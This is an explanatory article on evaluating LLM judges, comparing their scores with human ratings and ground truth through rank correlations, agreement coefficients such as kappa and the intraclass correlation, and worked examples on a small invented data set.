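# Measuring the calibration of LLM judge scores against human ratings and ground truth

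## What an LLM judge's score is and what it can be checked against

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares answers, usually ones written by other language models. Developers turned to such judges because paying people to rate every answer is slow and costs more with each new model or prompt. They use the scores to make decisions, such as which model to release or which answer to show a user. The quality of those decisions depends on how well the scores track what the developer cares about. Researchers test this by comparing the scores with labels from another source, but they disagree about which labels to use and what kind of match to require.

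### How a judge arrives at a score

In pointwise judging, the model is given one answer at a time and assigns it a number. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contains a question, a response, and an instruction to rate the response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The model writes some reasoning and then an integer, which is the pointwise score. It generates this integer the same way it generates any other text, so nothing in the procedure guarantees that a 7 on one question means the same as a 7 on another. Some prompts also include a reference answer, which helps when the judge may lack the relevant facts.

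In pairwise judging, the model sees two answers and names the better one or declares a tie. The order of the answers tends to influence judges, so evaluators usually ask twice with the order swapped and combine the replies. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, did this with five judge models on 4,000 "battles" from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the responses of two anonymous systems. A system won if the judge picked it both times, and any other result counted as a tie. Depending on the judge, the two replies were consistent in 78.5% to 89.4% of battles. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeBench*, used a different rule, under which a win in one order and a tie in the other still counts as a win, while two contradictory replies count as an error. A judge that often reverses its choice when the order is swapped will therefore have many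 ties under the first rule and many errors under the second.

Pointwise scoring produces many ties. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100 and found that it used only about twenty distinct values. On 7,000 pairs of answers, pointwise scores tied 59.8% of the time and pairwise verdicts 3.9%. In most of the pairs with tied pointwise scores (3,662), the reference label favoured one answer, and the same model agreed with the reference 78.5% of the time when asked to compare the two answers directly. *PersEvalBench* (2026) reports a similar gap on 403 pairs, where the task was to identify the response that made more appropriate use of a user's history. Pointwise scoring scored the right response higher in 63.0% of pairs and tied in 35.9%, while pairwise comparison was right 89.0% of the time.

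Pointwise scores are still used partly because they take fewer calls. Ten answers need ten pointwise calls, but they form 45 pairs, which need 90 calls if each pair is judged in both orders. Pairwise verdicts also don't show whether either answer is good. A teacher grading a student's proof needs a mark for that proof, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists rubric-based grading, educational feedback and reward modelling among the applications that need absolute judgments.

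### What people do with the scores

The most familiar use of judge scores is to compare systems by averaging the scores each system receives over many answers. When the judge compares answers in pairs instead, evaluators usually fit a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts. The model gives each system *i* a positive strength *s*ᵢ and sets the probability that system *i* beats system *j* to *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ). The systems are then ranked by their fitted strengths.

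In best-of-N selection, a system draws N answers to one prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest. Averaging over thousands of prompts doesn't help here, because the system makes each choice separately. Landesberg gives an example with four candidates of true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A perfect selector gets 0.90. If a judge gives all four the same top score, the choice is random and the expected quality is about 0.74. That judge may still look accurate across prompts overall if it can tell easy prompts from hard ones. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* benchmarks judges in this role on mathematics, coding and instruction following.

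Judge scores are also used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards whatever earned more. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares three sources for that reward: a model trained on human preferences, a rule-based check against a known answer, and a language model acting as judge. The rule-based check works only where a known answer exists. In other domains, which *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls non-verifiable, the reward has to come from a judge or preference model. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, puts the cost of such training at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Training is the only one of these uses in which the answers change in response to the scores, so the judge grades answers unlike those it was tested on.

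### Human ratings and ground truth

A reference label is what the evaluator checks the judge's score against, and it can be either a human rating or ground truth. A human rating records what a person thought of the answer, such as a score from 1 to 5 or a vote for one of two responses. Ground truth is a label determined by an objective check, such as whether an answer matches the known solution or a program passes its tests. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates ground truth with a flight-booking agent. The agent may say at the end that it has booked the flight, but the outcome that counts is whether a reservation exists in the database.

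Human ratings and ground truth can disagree about the same answer. Tan and colleagues argue that on hard questions people may favour the response that seems more plausible or is longer, so they built their benchmark without human preferences. They took difficult questions with known answers, had OpenAI's GPT-4o attempt each one several times, and kept the questions it got right only some of the time. Pairing a right attempt with a wrong one gave 350 pairs across general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Because the same model wrote both answers in a pair, a judge can infer little from their style about which is correct. Many strong models of the time, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing as judges.

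Human ratings are also a weaker reference than the phrase "gold standard" implies. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) examines how researchers use SummEval, a popular collection of human-rated news summaries. The original raters assessed five summaries side by side on a scale from 1 to 5. Later papers validated judges against those ratings but gave the judges a different task, such as scoring from 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, or applying a different definition of "fluency". Chatbot Arena provides an even weaker reference, a single user's vote on each battle. Han and Kim looked at battles in which three judges from different providers all picked a winner, and found that all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time. The rate would have been 3.5% if their disagreements with the voter were independent. The judges may share a bias, or many voters may have picked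 the worse response, and one vote per battle is not enough to tell which.

Ground-truth checks can also be wrong, though their errors are easier to find and fix. Anthropic describes an automatic grader that expected "96.124991…" and marked "96.12" wrong. Tan and colleagues had a similar problem with answer formats, so they used a second model to extract each solution and dropped every response on which that model and the automatic check disagreed. A larger limitation is that some tasks, such as writing a condolence letter, have no test suite. People disagree about which reference should be the standard.

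### One answer at a time, or one system at a time

An evaluator also has to decide whether to compare the judge with people on individual items or on the ranking of whole systems. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which deals with search engines, describes these as the two common checks. They can give very different results. On Han and Kim's battles, agreement with individual votes was low for all five judges, with a median of 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the same judges ranked nine systems, their agreement with the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, on a scale where 1 means the identical order. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.30 on individual votes and 0.89 on the ranking.

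A judge can be poor at scoring single answers but good at evaluating systems because random errors cancel when scores are averaged. Averaging does not remove errors that favour particular systems, which is why Gera, Boni and colleagues (2025), in *JuStRank*, object to testing judges only on single responses without regard to which system wrote them.

The arithmetic is easy to follow when the judge just marks each answer correct or incorrect, the case that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) takes up. Let θ be the share of a system's answers that really are correct. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the judge passes a correct answer, and *q*₀ the chance that it rejects an incorrect one. The share of answers the judge passes is then

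*p* = *q*₁θ + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − θ).

If *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.7, a system that is right half the time gets a pass rate of 45% + 15% = 60%, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 54% + 12% = 66%. Both pass rates are too high, but the better system still ranks first. If the judge is more lenient with the weaker system, perhaps because of its style, and catches only half of its wrong answers, that system's pass rate rises to 45% + 25% = 70%, and it ranks first instead. Collecting more answers would not help, because this error does not average out.

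### Two meanings of "calibration"

The word "calibration" has two meanings in this field. In the loose sense, a judge is calibrated when its scores match people's. Anthropic uses the word this way when it advises teams to calibrate judges closely with human experts so that their grades diverge little. In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) use a small set of answers scored by both the judge and humans to fit a function from judge scores to human scores, then apply it to new judge scores. Their preferred function matches percentiles, so a score at the judge's 80th percentile becomes the human score at the raters' 80th percentile. Adjusting raw scores using labelled examples is called recalibration. It can correct a judge that is consistently too generous, but it does not make the judge better at telling good answers from bad. Across all the methods Subasic and colleagues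 tried, the typical rank agreement between judge and human scores was the same before and after recalibration.

In the strict sense, which comes from forecasting, a score is calibrated when the probability it gives matches how often the predicted outcome occurs. If a forecaster says "70% chance of rain" on a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies the same test to a small trained grader that outputs the probability that an answer is correct. The test is to group the predictions into bins and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of its answers that are correct.

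Most LLM judges do not output a probability, so someone has to extract one. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried three ways of doing this for pairwise verdicts. They asked the judge to state its confidence, asked it the same question ten times and measured how often it gave its most common verdict, and read the probability it assigned to the token "A" or "B" as its final output. Most of the 14 models they tested on the JudgeBench pairs were overconfident. GPT-4o's stated confidence clustered between 90% and 100%, but it picked the correct answer in just under half the pairs.

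A judge can be well calibrated against human ratings but badly calibrated against ground truth. If raters give fluent wrong answers a 4, a judge that matches the raters perfectly will also give them a 4.

### Ten invented answers

A small made-up data set illustrates these distinctions. People and a judge have each scored the same ten answers from 1 to 5, and every question has a known solution, which provides ground truth. Answers A to F respond to six different prompts, while G, H, I and J all respond to a seventh. Much of J is repetitive padding.

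| Answer | Prompt | Human rating | Judge score | Correct? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | no |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | no |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | no |
| D | 4 | 2 | 3 | no |
| E | 5 | 3 | 4 | no |
| F | 6 | 3 | 4 | yes |
| G | 7 | 4 | 5 | no |
| H | 7 | 4 | 5 | yes |
| I | 7 | 5 | 5 | yes |
| J (padded) | 7 | 3 | 5 | no |

The raters preferred G, which is wrong, to F, which is right. On prompt 7 the judge gave all four answers its top score.

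Is this a good judge? That depends on what one asks of it. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, point out that agreement with human raters on a small sample gives limited assurance about how a judge will handle ordinary variations in its input, such as a change of layout or a longer wording. Their software runs separate tests for separate kinds of failure, and none of the four judges they tried was reliable on all four of their benchmarks. Researchers hold judges to at least five demands:

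- The judge should put answers in the same order as people do, whatever numbers it uses to do it.
- It should give the same labels as people, and do so more often than luck would explain.
- Each score should have a fixed meaning, so that a 5 goes with a known chance that the answer is correct.
- The score should not move when someone pads, trims or reformats an answer and leaves its content alone.
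- When several answers to one prompt compete, the one the judge scores highest should be the best of them, or close to it.

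## The case for rank correlation: the judge orders answers as people do

Most decisions that people base on judge scores require only a ranking. A developer choosing between two models wants to know which is better, and a system that generates ten answers and shows one needs to pick the best. If the judge ranks the answers in the same order as human raters, neither decision depends on whether it gives the best answer a 5 or an 83. Rank correlation measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of the same items.

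Human raters also tend to agree on order, even though some give high marks freely and others almost never do. In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had 47 business experts write 413 executive tasks and grade the answers of six language models. The researchers then calculated the share of tasks each model solved according to the ten harshest graders and according to the ten most lenient. The two groups ranked the models in nearly the same order, although the harsh graders did not clearly separate the top two. A judge could use a different scale from either group and still reproduce that ranking.

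Rank correlation does not change under monotone rescaling, meaning any change to the scores that preserves their order and ties. A researcher can therefore compare a judge's scores out of 100 with human ratings out of 5 without converting one scale to the other.

### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Researchers usually report one of three coefficients. Each runs from −1 to 1, and unrelated scores give a value near 0. Pearson's *r* is not strictly a rank correlation, because it measures how close the points lie to a straight line, but papers often use it for the same purpose. If answer *i* has human rating *x*ᵢ and judge score *y*ᵢ, and *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages, then

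*r* = Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*) / √[Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²].

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks. The lowest score gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and tied answers each get the average of the ranks they occupy.

Kendall's τ counts pairs. Among *n* answers there are *P* = *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Let *C* be the number of pairs that the judge and the raters put in the same order, and *D* the number they put in opposite orders. Let *T*ₓ be the number of pairs tied in the human ratings and *T*ᵧ the number tied in the judge's scores. The version that allows for ties, called τ-b, is

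τ-b = (*C* − *D*) / √[(*P* − *T*ₓ)(*P* − *T*ᵧ)].

Without ties, τ reduces to (*C* − *D*)/*P*, so the share of pairs in opposite orders is (1 − τ)/2. A τ of 0.8 means that the judge and the human raters order one pair in ten differently.

For the ten invented answers, the human ratings average 2.8 and the judge's scores average 3.8. Pearson's *r* is 13.6/√(15.6 × 13.6) = 0.93. For Spearman's ρ, the three answers that people rated 3 share rank 6 and the judge's four 5s share rank 8.5, so ρ is 73/√(79 × 76) = 0.94. Kendall's τ-b compares the answers in 45 pairs. The judge and the raters order 34 pairs the same way and none in opposite ways, while six pairs are tied in the human ratings and nine in the judge's scores, so τ-b is 34/√(39 × 36) = 0.91.

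All three values would normally count as excellent, even though the judge scores a full point too high on average. They respond differently to rescaling. If the judge's 5s all became 100s, *r* would drop to 0.79, while ρ and τ-b would not change. A few extreme scores can also shift Pearson's *r* more than the other two.

### Single answers and whole systems

Each point in the calculation can be one answer or one system's average over many answers. Arnal and colleagues' data allow both calculations. They gave their experts' grading rubric to a judge, the model DeepSeek v4-Pro. On individual tasks, its ordering of the six answers had a τ of 0.48 with a single expert's. These are the averages over all the tasks, on a scale from 1 to 5:

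| Model | Experts' average | Judge's average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 |

The judge ranks the systems in the same order as people do, so τ over systems is 1. If the judge's errors on different tasks are independent, its error in an average over 413 tasks is about a twentieth of its error on a single task.

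Some judges need far fewer answers than that. Han and Kim took 23 pairs of systems for which Chatbot Arena voters had a clear preference and measured how many battles it took to recover that preference reliably. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as judges, 25 verdicts were enough on 22 pairs. With human votes, it took 50 or more on eight pairs, because single voters are noisy too. With GPT-6 Luna as judge, even the largest samples they tried did not recover the preference reliably on 16 pairs, which suggests an error that averaging does not remove.

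Averaging leaves few points to compare. Nine systems form only 36 pairs, so a τ of 0.89 means that two pairs are in the wrong order, and a τ of 0.67 means that six are. Han and Kim also simulated judges that disagreed with voters as often as the real judges did, but at random. Every real judge's τ fell within the range these simulations produced, so the ranking alone could not show whether a judge favoured particular systems, but a direct comparison of scores could. For instance, voters placed Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, while two newer Claude models acting as judges placed it fourth.

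A rank correlation across only five systems is close to uninformative. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models interpret remarks from interviews with teachers, and found a ρ of 0.60 between the judge's ranking of the models and the human one. Unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 28% of the time (*p* = 0.28). Gera and colleagues had much firmer evidence, from 63 systems that each answered 500 prompts. The best of their 48 judge set-ups reached a τ of 0.83 against the Chatbot Arena ranking, but still put roughly 165 of the 1,953 pairs of systems in the wrong order.

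### What values researchers report

Correlation with human judgments has been the standard evidence for LLM judges from early on. G-Eval (Liu et al., 2023) had GPT-4 score generated text against written criteria, and *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) credits it with showing strong alignment with people on several tasks. G-Eval also used probability-weighted scoring, which averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each, and so produces fewer ties than taking the one score the model writes. For whole systems, an early example was the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval (Dubois et al., 2024), which adjusts a judge's win rates for the length of the answers. The survey *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) lists it among several judge-based leaderboards whose creators checked them against established rankings such as Chatbot Arena's.

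Judges have changed a good deal since then, but the way researchers validate them has changed less. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) describes open models fine-tuned for judging and judges trained by reinforcement learning to reason about an answer. To validate its judge, *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) had human raters score 100 outputs with the judge's rubric. Pearson's *r* was 0.88 for factuality and 0.86 for fluency, and Spearman's ρ was 0.86 and 0.75. The paper treats the tiny *p*-values as proof that the judge is reliable, but a small *p*-value only rules out a correlation of zero. With 100 outputs, an *r* of 0.33 would also have a *p*-value below 0.001.

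Those correlations are on the high side. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and compared the correlations between judges and experts in 13 of them. The values ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. The highest came from a rubric for psychosocial safety, and the low ones were mostly in open-ended counselling and in clinical text scored on many dimensions. Ten of the 13 studies reported Pearson's *r* and three reported Spearman's ρ, so the median mixes two measures and is only a rough guide. Results can also vary widely within one study. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), the same judge's scores correlated with human ratings at ρ = 0.58 for image generation, 0.17 for outreach messages and 0.16 for inventing acronyms.

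One way to assess whether 0.69 is good is to compare it with how well people do. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the average correlation between two of the 16 expert raters was only 0.16, and the judge's correlation with the experts' average was well above that. This comparison favors the judge, because an average of 16 people contains much less noise than one person's ratings. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) uses a fairer test, comparing each rater with the average of all the others. GPT-5 as judge tracked the group better than 29 of 36 raters did, and about as well as the average of two random raters.

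Arnal and colleagues also compared the judge with individual experts, and it still agreed with a single expert more than two experts agreed with each other. Two experts' orderings of the same answers had a τ between 0.34 and 0.43, depending on the grading method, while the judge's τ with a single expert was between 0.47 and 0.51. They reject the conclusion that the judge represents the average person better than another expert would, and regard the higher correlation as an artefact of the judge exaggerating differences. In the table above, the judge's averages run from 2.72 to 4.54, while the experts' run from 3.04 to 4.14.

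### What the order hides

A simple model shows when that explanation works. Suppose the judge's score is *a* + *bx* + *e*, where *x* is the human rating, *a* is a fixed amount of leniency, *b* is how strongly the judge responds to quality, and *e* is random error unrelated to *x*. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, fit a regression of this kind, with extra terms for a judge's favouritism towards its own answers. If σₓ and σₑ are the standard deviations of the human ratings and of the error, then

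*r* = *b*σₓ / √(*b*²σₓ² + σₑ²).

Doubling both *b* and the error leaves *r* unchanged. Doubling *b* alone raises it, for example from 0.71 to 0.89 when σₓ and σₑ are both 1 and *b* goes from 1 to 2. The same broadly holds for τ. Stretching scores that already include the error cannot change their order, but if the gaps between good and bad answers widen and the error does not, random error is less likely to reverse the order. So exaggeration could explain the *EuroExec* result only if the judge's errors did not grow in proportion. In that case the judge was ordering the answers more consistently than one expert does, and "artefact" seems too harsh, although the sizes of the differences would still be wrong.

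A judge can order answers much as people do and still greatly overstate the differences between them. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) gives an example. A decompiler turns a compiled program back into source code, but the result is hard to read and full of names like "param_1". Asjad had a language model add descriptive names and comments, then had a judge and a human rater score 20 pairs of raw and refined functions for usefulness, from 1 to 5. Their scores had a ρ of 0.77, and both nearly always preferred the refined version. But the human's average rose by 1.25 points, from 3.00 to 4.25, while the judge's rose by 3.45, from 1.30 to 4.75, which is 2.8 times as much.

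Most of the difference came from the raw code, which the judge rated almost useless and the human rated passable. The only human rater had no experience of reverse engineering and, when rating four of the pairs again, gave the same score only a quarter of the time, so the judge may have been closer to the truth. Someone deciding whether the refinement is worthwhile would still get very different answers from the judge's scores and the human's, even though the two correlate well. Gera and colleagues found the same tendency in scores for whole systems, where some judges, which they call decisive, consistently widen the gap between strong and weak systems.

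Leniency is even easier to miss, because *a* does not appear in the formula for *r*. Tiwari detected it with signed bias, the average of the judge's score minus the human score, and mean absolute error, the average size of that difference regardless of direction. The signed bias for the ten invented answers is exactly one point. In Tiwari's study, two small, older judge models scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, and nine people rated the same answers. On average, Llama-3-8B scored 23.0 points above the human ratings and Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5 points above them. Their correlations with people were poor, at 0.28 and 0.34, but subtracting the bias would not have changed either correlation.

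Rank correlation may also fail to reveal a compressed scale. In Spiliopoulou and colleagues' data, the average scores that judges gave to different models mostly fell between 0.90 and 1.0. If a judge squeezes its scores into a narrow band but keeps them distinct, the rank correlation doesn't change. If the judge can only give whole numbers, squeezing them creates ties, and the effect depends on how the researcher handles those ties.

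### How ties are counted

The ten invented answers show how much this choice can matter. People gave different ratings to the two answers in 39 of the 45 pairs. The judge ordered 34 of those pairs correctly and tied the other five, all of which come from G, H, I and J, the four answers to prompt 7. Dropping every tied pair leaves only the 34 correct ones, so the coefficient is 1.00. Dividing by all 45 pairs instead gives 0.76, and τ-b lies between the two at 0.91. If a judge gives every answer the same score, τ-b is undefined because its formula divides by zero.

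Averaging over systems can hide ties almost completely. In the study by Han and colleagues, the judge gave the top mark for coherence to 59 of the 60 interpretations that people had also rated, so its coherence score was useless for telling them apart. Yet the five models' average coherence scores, all between 4.88 and 5.00 when rescaled to five points, had a ρ of 0.67 with the human ranking, the highest of any of the judge's scores. The models' order on coherence depended entirely on the few answers that got less than the top mark.

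The treatment of ties also helps explain why Han and Kim found low agreement on single battles but, for some judges, high agreement on rankings. They removed all battles in which the voter declared a tie, but the judges declared ties in 12% to 22% of the rest. Each of those ties counted as a mismatch in the comparison with individual votes, but as half a win for each system in the ranking.

### The reply: only the order is used

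Defenders of rank correlation can accept all of these findings and still argue that errors of scale do no harm when people use only the order. Someone picking one of the six models in *EuroExec* would make the same choice from the judge's averages as from the experts'. Han and colleagues recommend using judges similarly, to discard weak models before people examine the rest. Their judge's scores were off by 0.91 points on average, but the judge and the human raters put the same two models at the bottom. A wrong scale is also easier to repair than a wrong order, because recalibration can correct leniency but a monotone rescaling cannot put misordered answers in the right order.

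The reply is right about decisions that use the order directly, but an average also depends on the size of the scores. Suppose system X's two answers score 5 and 2, and system Y's both score 4. Y has the higher average, 4 to 3.5. If the judge gave X's better answer 10 instead of 5, the order of the four answers would not change, but X would now lead by 6 to 4. Win rates avoid this problem because they count only how often one system's answer beats another's. In practice the choice may matter little. In Gera and colleagues' comparison, the best result used win rates and had a τ of 0.83, and the best result from plain averages was 0.82.

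Best-of-N selection depends on the order of answers to the same prompt, which a correlation over answers to many prompts does not test directly. A high correlation over a wide range of systems also does not guarantee a good ranking within a narrower range. *The Progress Illusion* (2025) reports that evaluators using a single reference answer ranked systems well only within particular ranges of ability, even when their overall correlation was high.

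Some uses depend on the actual score. Arnal and colleagues counted a task as solved only if the answer averaged at least 3 on the rubric and met 60% of a checklist. The experts gave Mistral Large an overall rubric average just above 3 and the judge gave it one well below 3, although both ranked the model last. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore uses correlation only as a first test. Of 54 judges, 36 reached an *r* of at least 0.80, but nine of those fell short of human level on a further test that compared the labels themselves.

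## The case for agreement coefficients: the judge gives the labels people give

When a judge replaces a human rater, the labels themselves matter. A developer who lets a judge decide which draft replies are good enough to send needs it to pass the replies a rater would pass. A high correlation with human ratings can't guarantee that, because a judge can rank every reply in the same order as people would and still pass twice as many.

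People don't always agree with each other, so a judge shouldn't be expected to match every human label. A fairer standard is that the judge should agree with the raters about as well as another rater would. How much agreement is enough then depends on the task. Agreement of 66% would be poor for spotting spelling mistakes, but two experts comparing chatbot responses may not agree any more often than that.

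### Kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of answers that get the same label from both. Its weakness is that some matches happen by luck. If a judge and a rater each passed 90% of answers at random, they would still agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the human rater each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

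Of the ten invented answers, only answer I gets the same score from the judge and the human raters, so exact agreement is 10%. The label frequencies alone would produce 18% agreement, so kappa is (0.10 − 0.18)/0.82 = −0.10. By this measure the judge does slightly worse than random scoring, although its Spearman correlation with people is 0.94. Kappa is low because the judge scores almost every answer one point too high. Subtracting 1 from all its scores makes eight of the ten match and raises kappa to 0.74, while the Spearman correlation stays at 0.94.

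Plain kappa counts a 4 instead of a 5 as no better than a 1 instead of a 5. Weighted kappa gives credit for near misses. The most common version uses squared differences:

κ_w = 1 − (average squared difference observed) / (average squared difference expected by chance).

For the invented answers this is 1 − 1.2/3.92 = 0.69. The same quantity has a second form that shows how it relates to Pearson's *r*. If *s*ₓ and *s*ᵧ are the standard deviations of the human and judge scores and *s*ₓᵧ is their covariance, then

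κ_w = 2*s*ₓᵧ / [*s*ₓ² + *s*ᵧ² + (*x̄* − *ȳ*)²], while *r* = *s*ₓᵧ / (*s*ₓ*s*ᵧ).

When scores are positively related, κ_w equals *r* if the judge and the raters have the same average and spread, and is lower otherwise. It therefore detects the leniency and exaggeration that correlation misses.

Krippendorff's alpha is designed for panels of any size, including those where raters skip some answers. It is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between labels for the same answer and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between any two labels in the data. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement. With squared differences, alpha for the invented answers is 1 − 1.2/3.6 = 0.67.

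The intraclass correlation divides the variation in scores into three parts: real differences between answers (σ²ₐ), differences in how generous the raters are (σ²ᵣ), and leftover error (σ²ₑ). It is the share that comes from the answers:

ICC = σ²ₐ / (σ²ₐ + σ²ᵣ + σ²ₑ).

For the invented answers, the coefficient is 1.51/(1.51 + 0.49 + 0.11) = 0.72. Statisticians call this version ICC(2,1). Another version leaves out σ²ᵣ, so differences in leniency don't affect it, and would give 0.93.

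| Measure | Judge's scores as given | After subtracting 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact agreement | 10% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.10 | 0.74 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared differences) | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Researchers often describe kappa using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and anything higher is "almost perfect". On that scale the same ten pairs of scores show "poor" agreement by plain kappa and "substantial" agreement by weighted kappa. Readers therefore need to know which weights, if any, a paper used to interpret the kappa it reports.

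### Yes-or-no labels

Many judges now mark each criterion on a checklist as met or unmet. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows that with only two labels, Pearson's *r*, Spearman's ρ, Kendall's τ-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all equal. Spearman's ρ matches Pearson's *r* because turning 0s and 1s into ranks replaces them with two other values, and Pearson's *r* doesn't change under that kind of rescaling. Kendall's count of pairs reduces to the same formula. Reporting three of these coefficients for yes-or-no labels therefore provides no more evidence than reporting one.

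Kappa is different. Let *p* be the share of answers that people pass, *q* the share that the judge passes, and *a* the share that both pass. Then

φ = (*a* − *pq*) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)] and κ = 2(*a* − *pq*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)].

φ and κ are equal when *p* = *q*, and otherwise κ is closer to zero. If a score of 4 or 5 counts as a pass for the invented answers, people pass G, H and I, and the judge passes those three plus E, F and J. Agreement is 70%, φ is 0.53 and κ is 0.44. φ and κ differ because the judge passes twice as many answers as people do.

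None of these numbers shows whether the judge is too lenient or too strict. If the raters had passed six answers and the judge only three of them, they would all be the same. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore advise researchers to publish the four underlying counts, or at least precision (the share of the judge's passes that people also pass) and recall (the share of people's passes that the judge also passes).

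Kappa also depends on how common each label is. A judge that labels 90% of good answers and 90% of bad answers correctly will agree with the reference 90% of the time, whatever the mix of answers. But its kappa is 0.80 if half the answers are bad and only 0.43 if one in twenty is. This drop is called the "kappa paradox", but it reflects a real weakness, because when bad answers are that rare, only about a third of the answers the judge rejects are actually bad. Kappas from data sets with different mixes of labels therefore aren't comparable, even for the same judge.

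Agreement also depends on how researchers handle abstentions. Some prompts let the judge reply that it cannot assess a criterion, and human raters may do the same. Rao and Callison-Burch work through an example of 100 items. Dropping every item on which either side abstained leaves 70, with 71% agreement and a kappa of 0.42. Treating an abstention as "unmet" gives 70% and 0.39, and treating it as a third label gives 60% and 0.37. The first method counts only the items that both sides labelled, so a judge can improve its result by abstaining whenever a case is hard. That result means little unless the researcher also reports how often the judge abstained. Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on LLM judges and found that researchers rarely explained how they handled abstentions, ties or invalid replies.

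### Twenty-one judges and the missing ties

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared exact agreement with kappa using about 541,000 judgments from 21 models on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 expert comparisons of two chatbot responses, JudgeBench is Tan and colleagues' set of 350 pairs with one correct answer each, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. On MT-Bench, exact agreement exceeded kappa by 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points, depending on the judge. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the experts 84.9% of the time, but its kappa, the highest of any judge, was only 0.511. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

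Norman and colleagues conclude that exact agreement greatly overstates how well judges can tell answers apart, and that kappa should be the headline figure. But chance probably explains only part of the gap between the two measures on MT-Bench. With two equally common labels, 84.9% agreement implies a kappa of 2 × 0.849 − 1 = 0.70. With three equally common labels (A wins, B wins or a tie), chance agreement is a third and the implied kappa rises to 0.77. Norman and colleagues attribute the large gap to MT-Bench's balanced labels, but balanced labels lower chance agreement, which makes the gap smaller.

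Ties are a more likely explanation. The exact-agreement figure excludes comparisons that the expert called a tie. Kappa appears to include them, although the paper does not say so outright. If kappa does include ties, and the three labels are about equally common, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to about 67% agreement. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports a similar result for OpenAI's GPT-4, which agreed with people on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons without ties and 66% with them. On this reading, about half of Gemini's 34-point gap comes from including ties and the other half from correcting for chance.

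The JudgeBench results also suggest that the two measures were calculated on different items. Gemini 3.1 Pro has higher exact agreement than Claude Opus 4.6 (96.4% to 95.6%) but a lower kappa (0.841 to 0.875). Both models match the same reference labels so often that their chance agreement should be nearly equal, so the model with higher exact agreement should also have the higher kappa. The mismatch could be due to pairs that a judge itself called a tie, if exact agreement left those out too.

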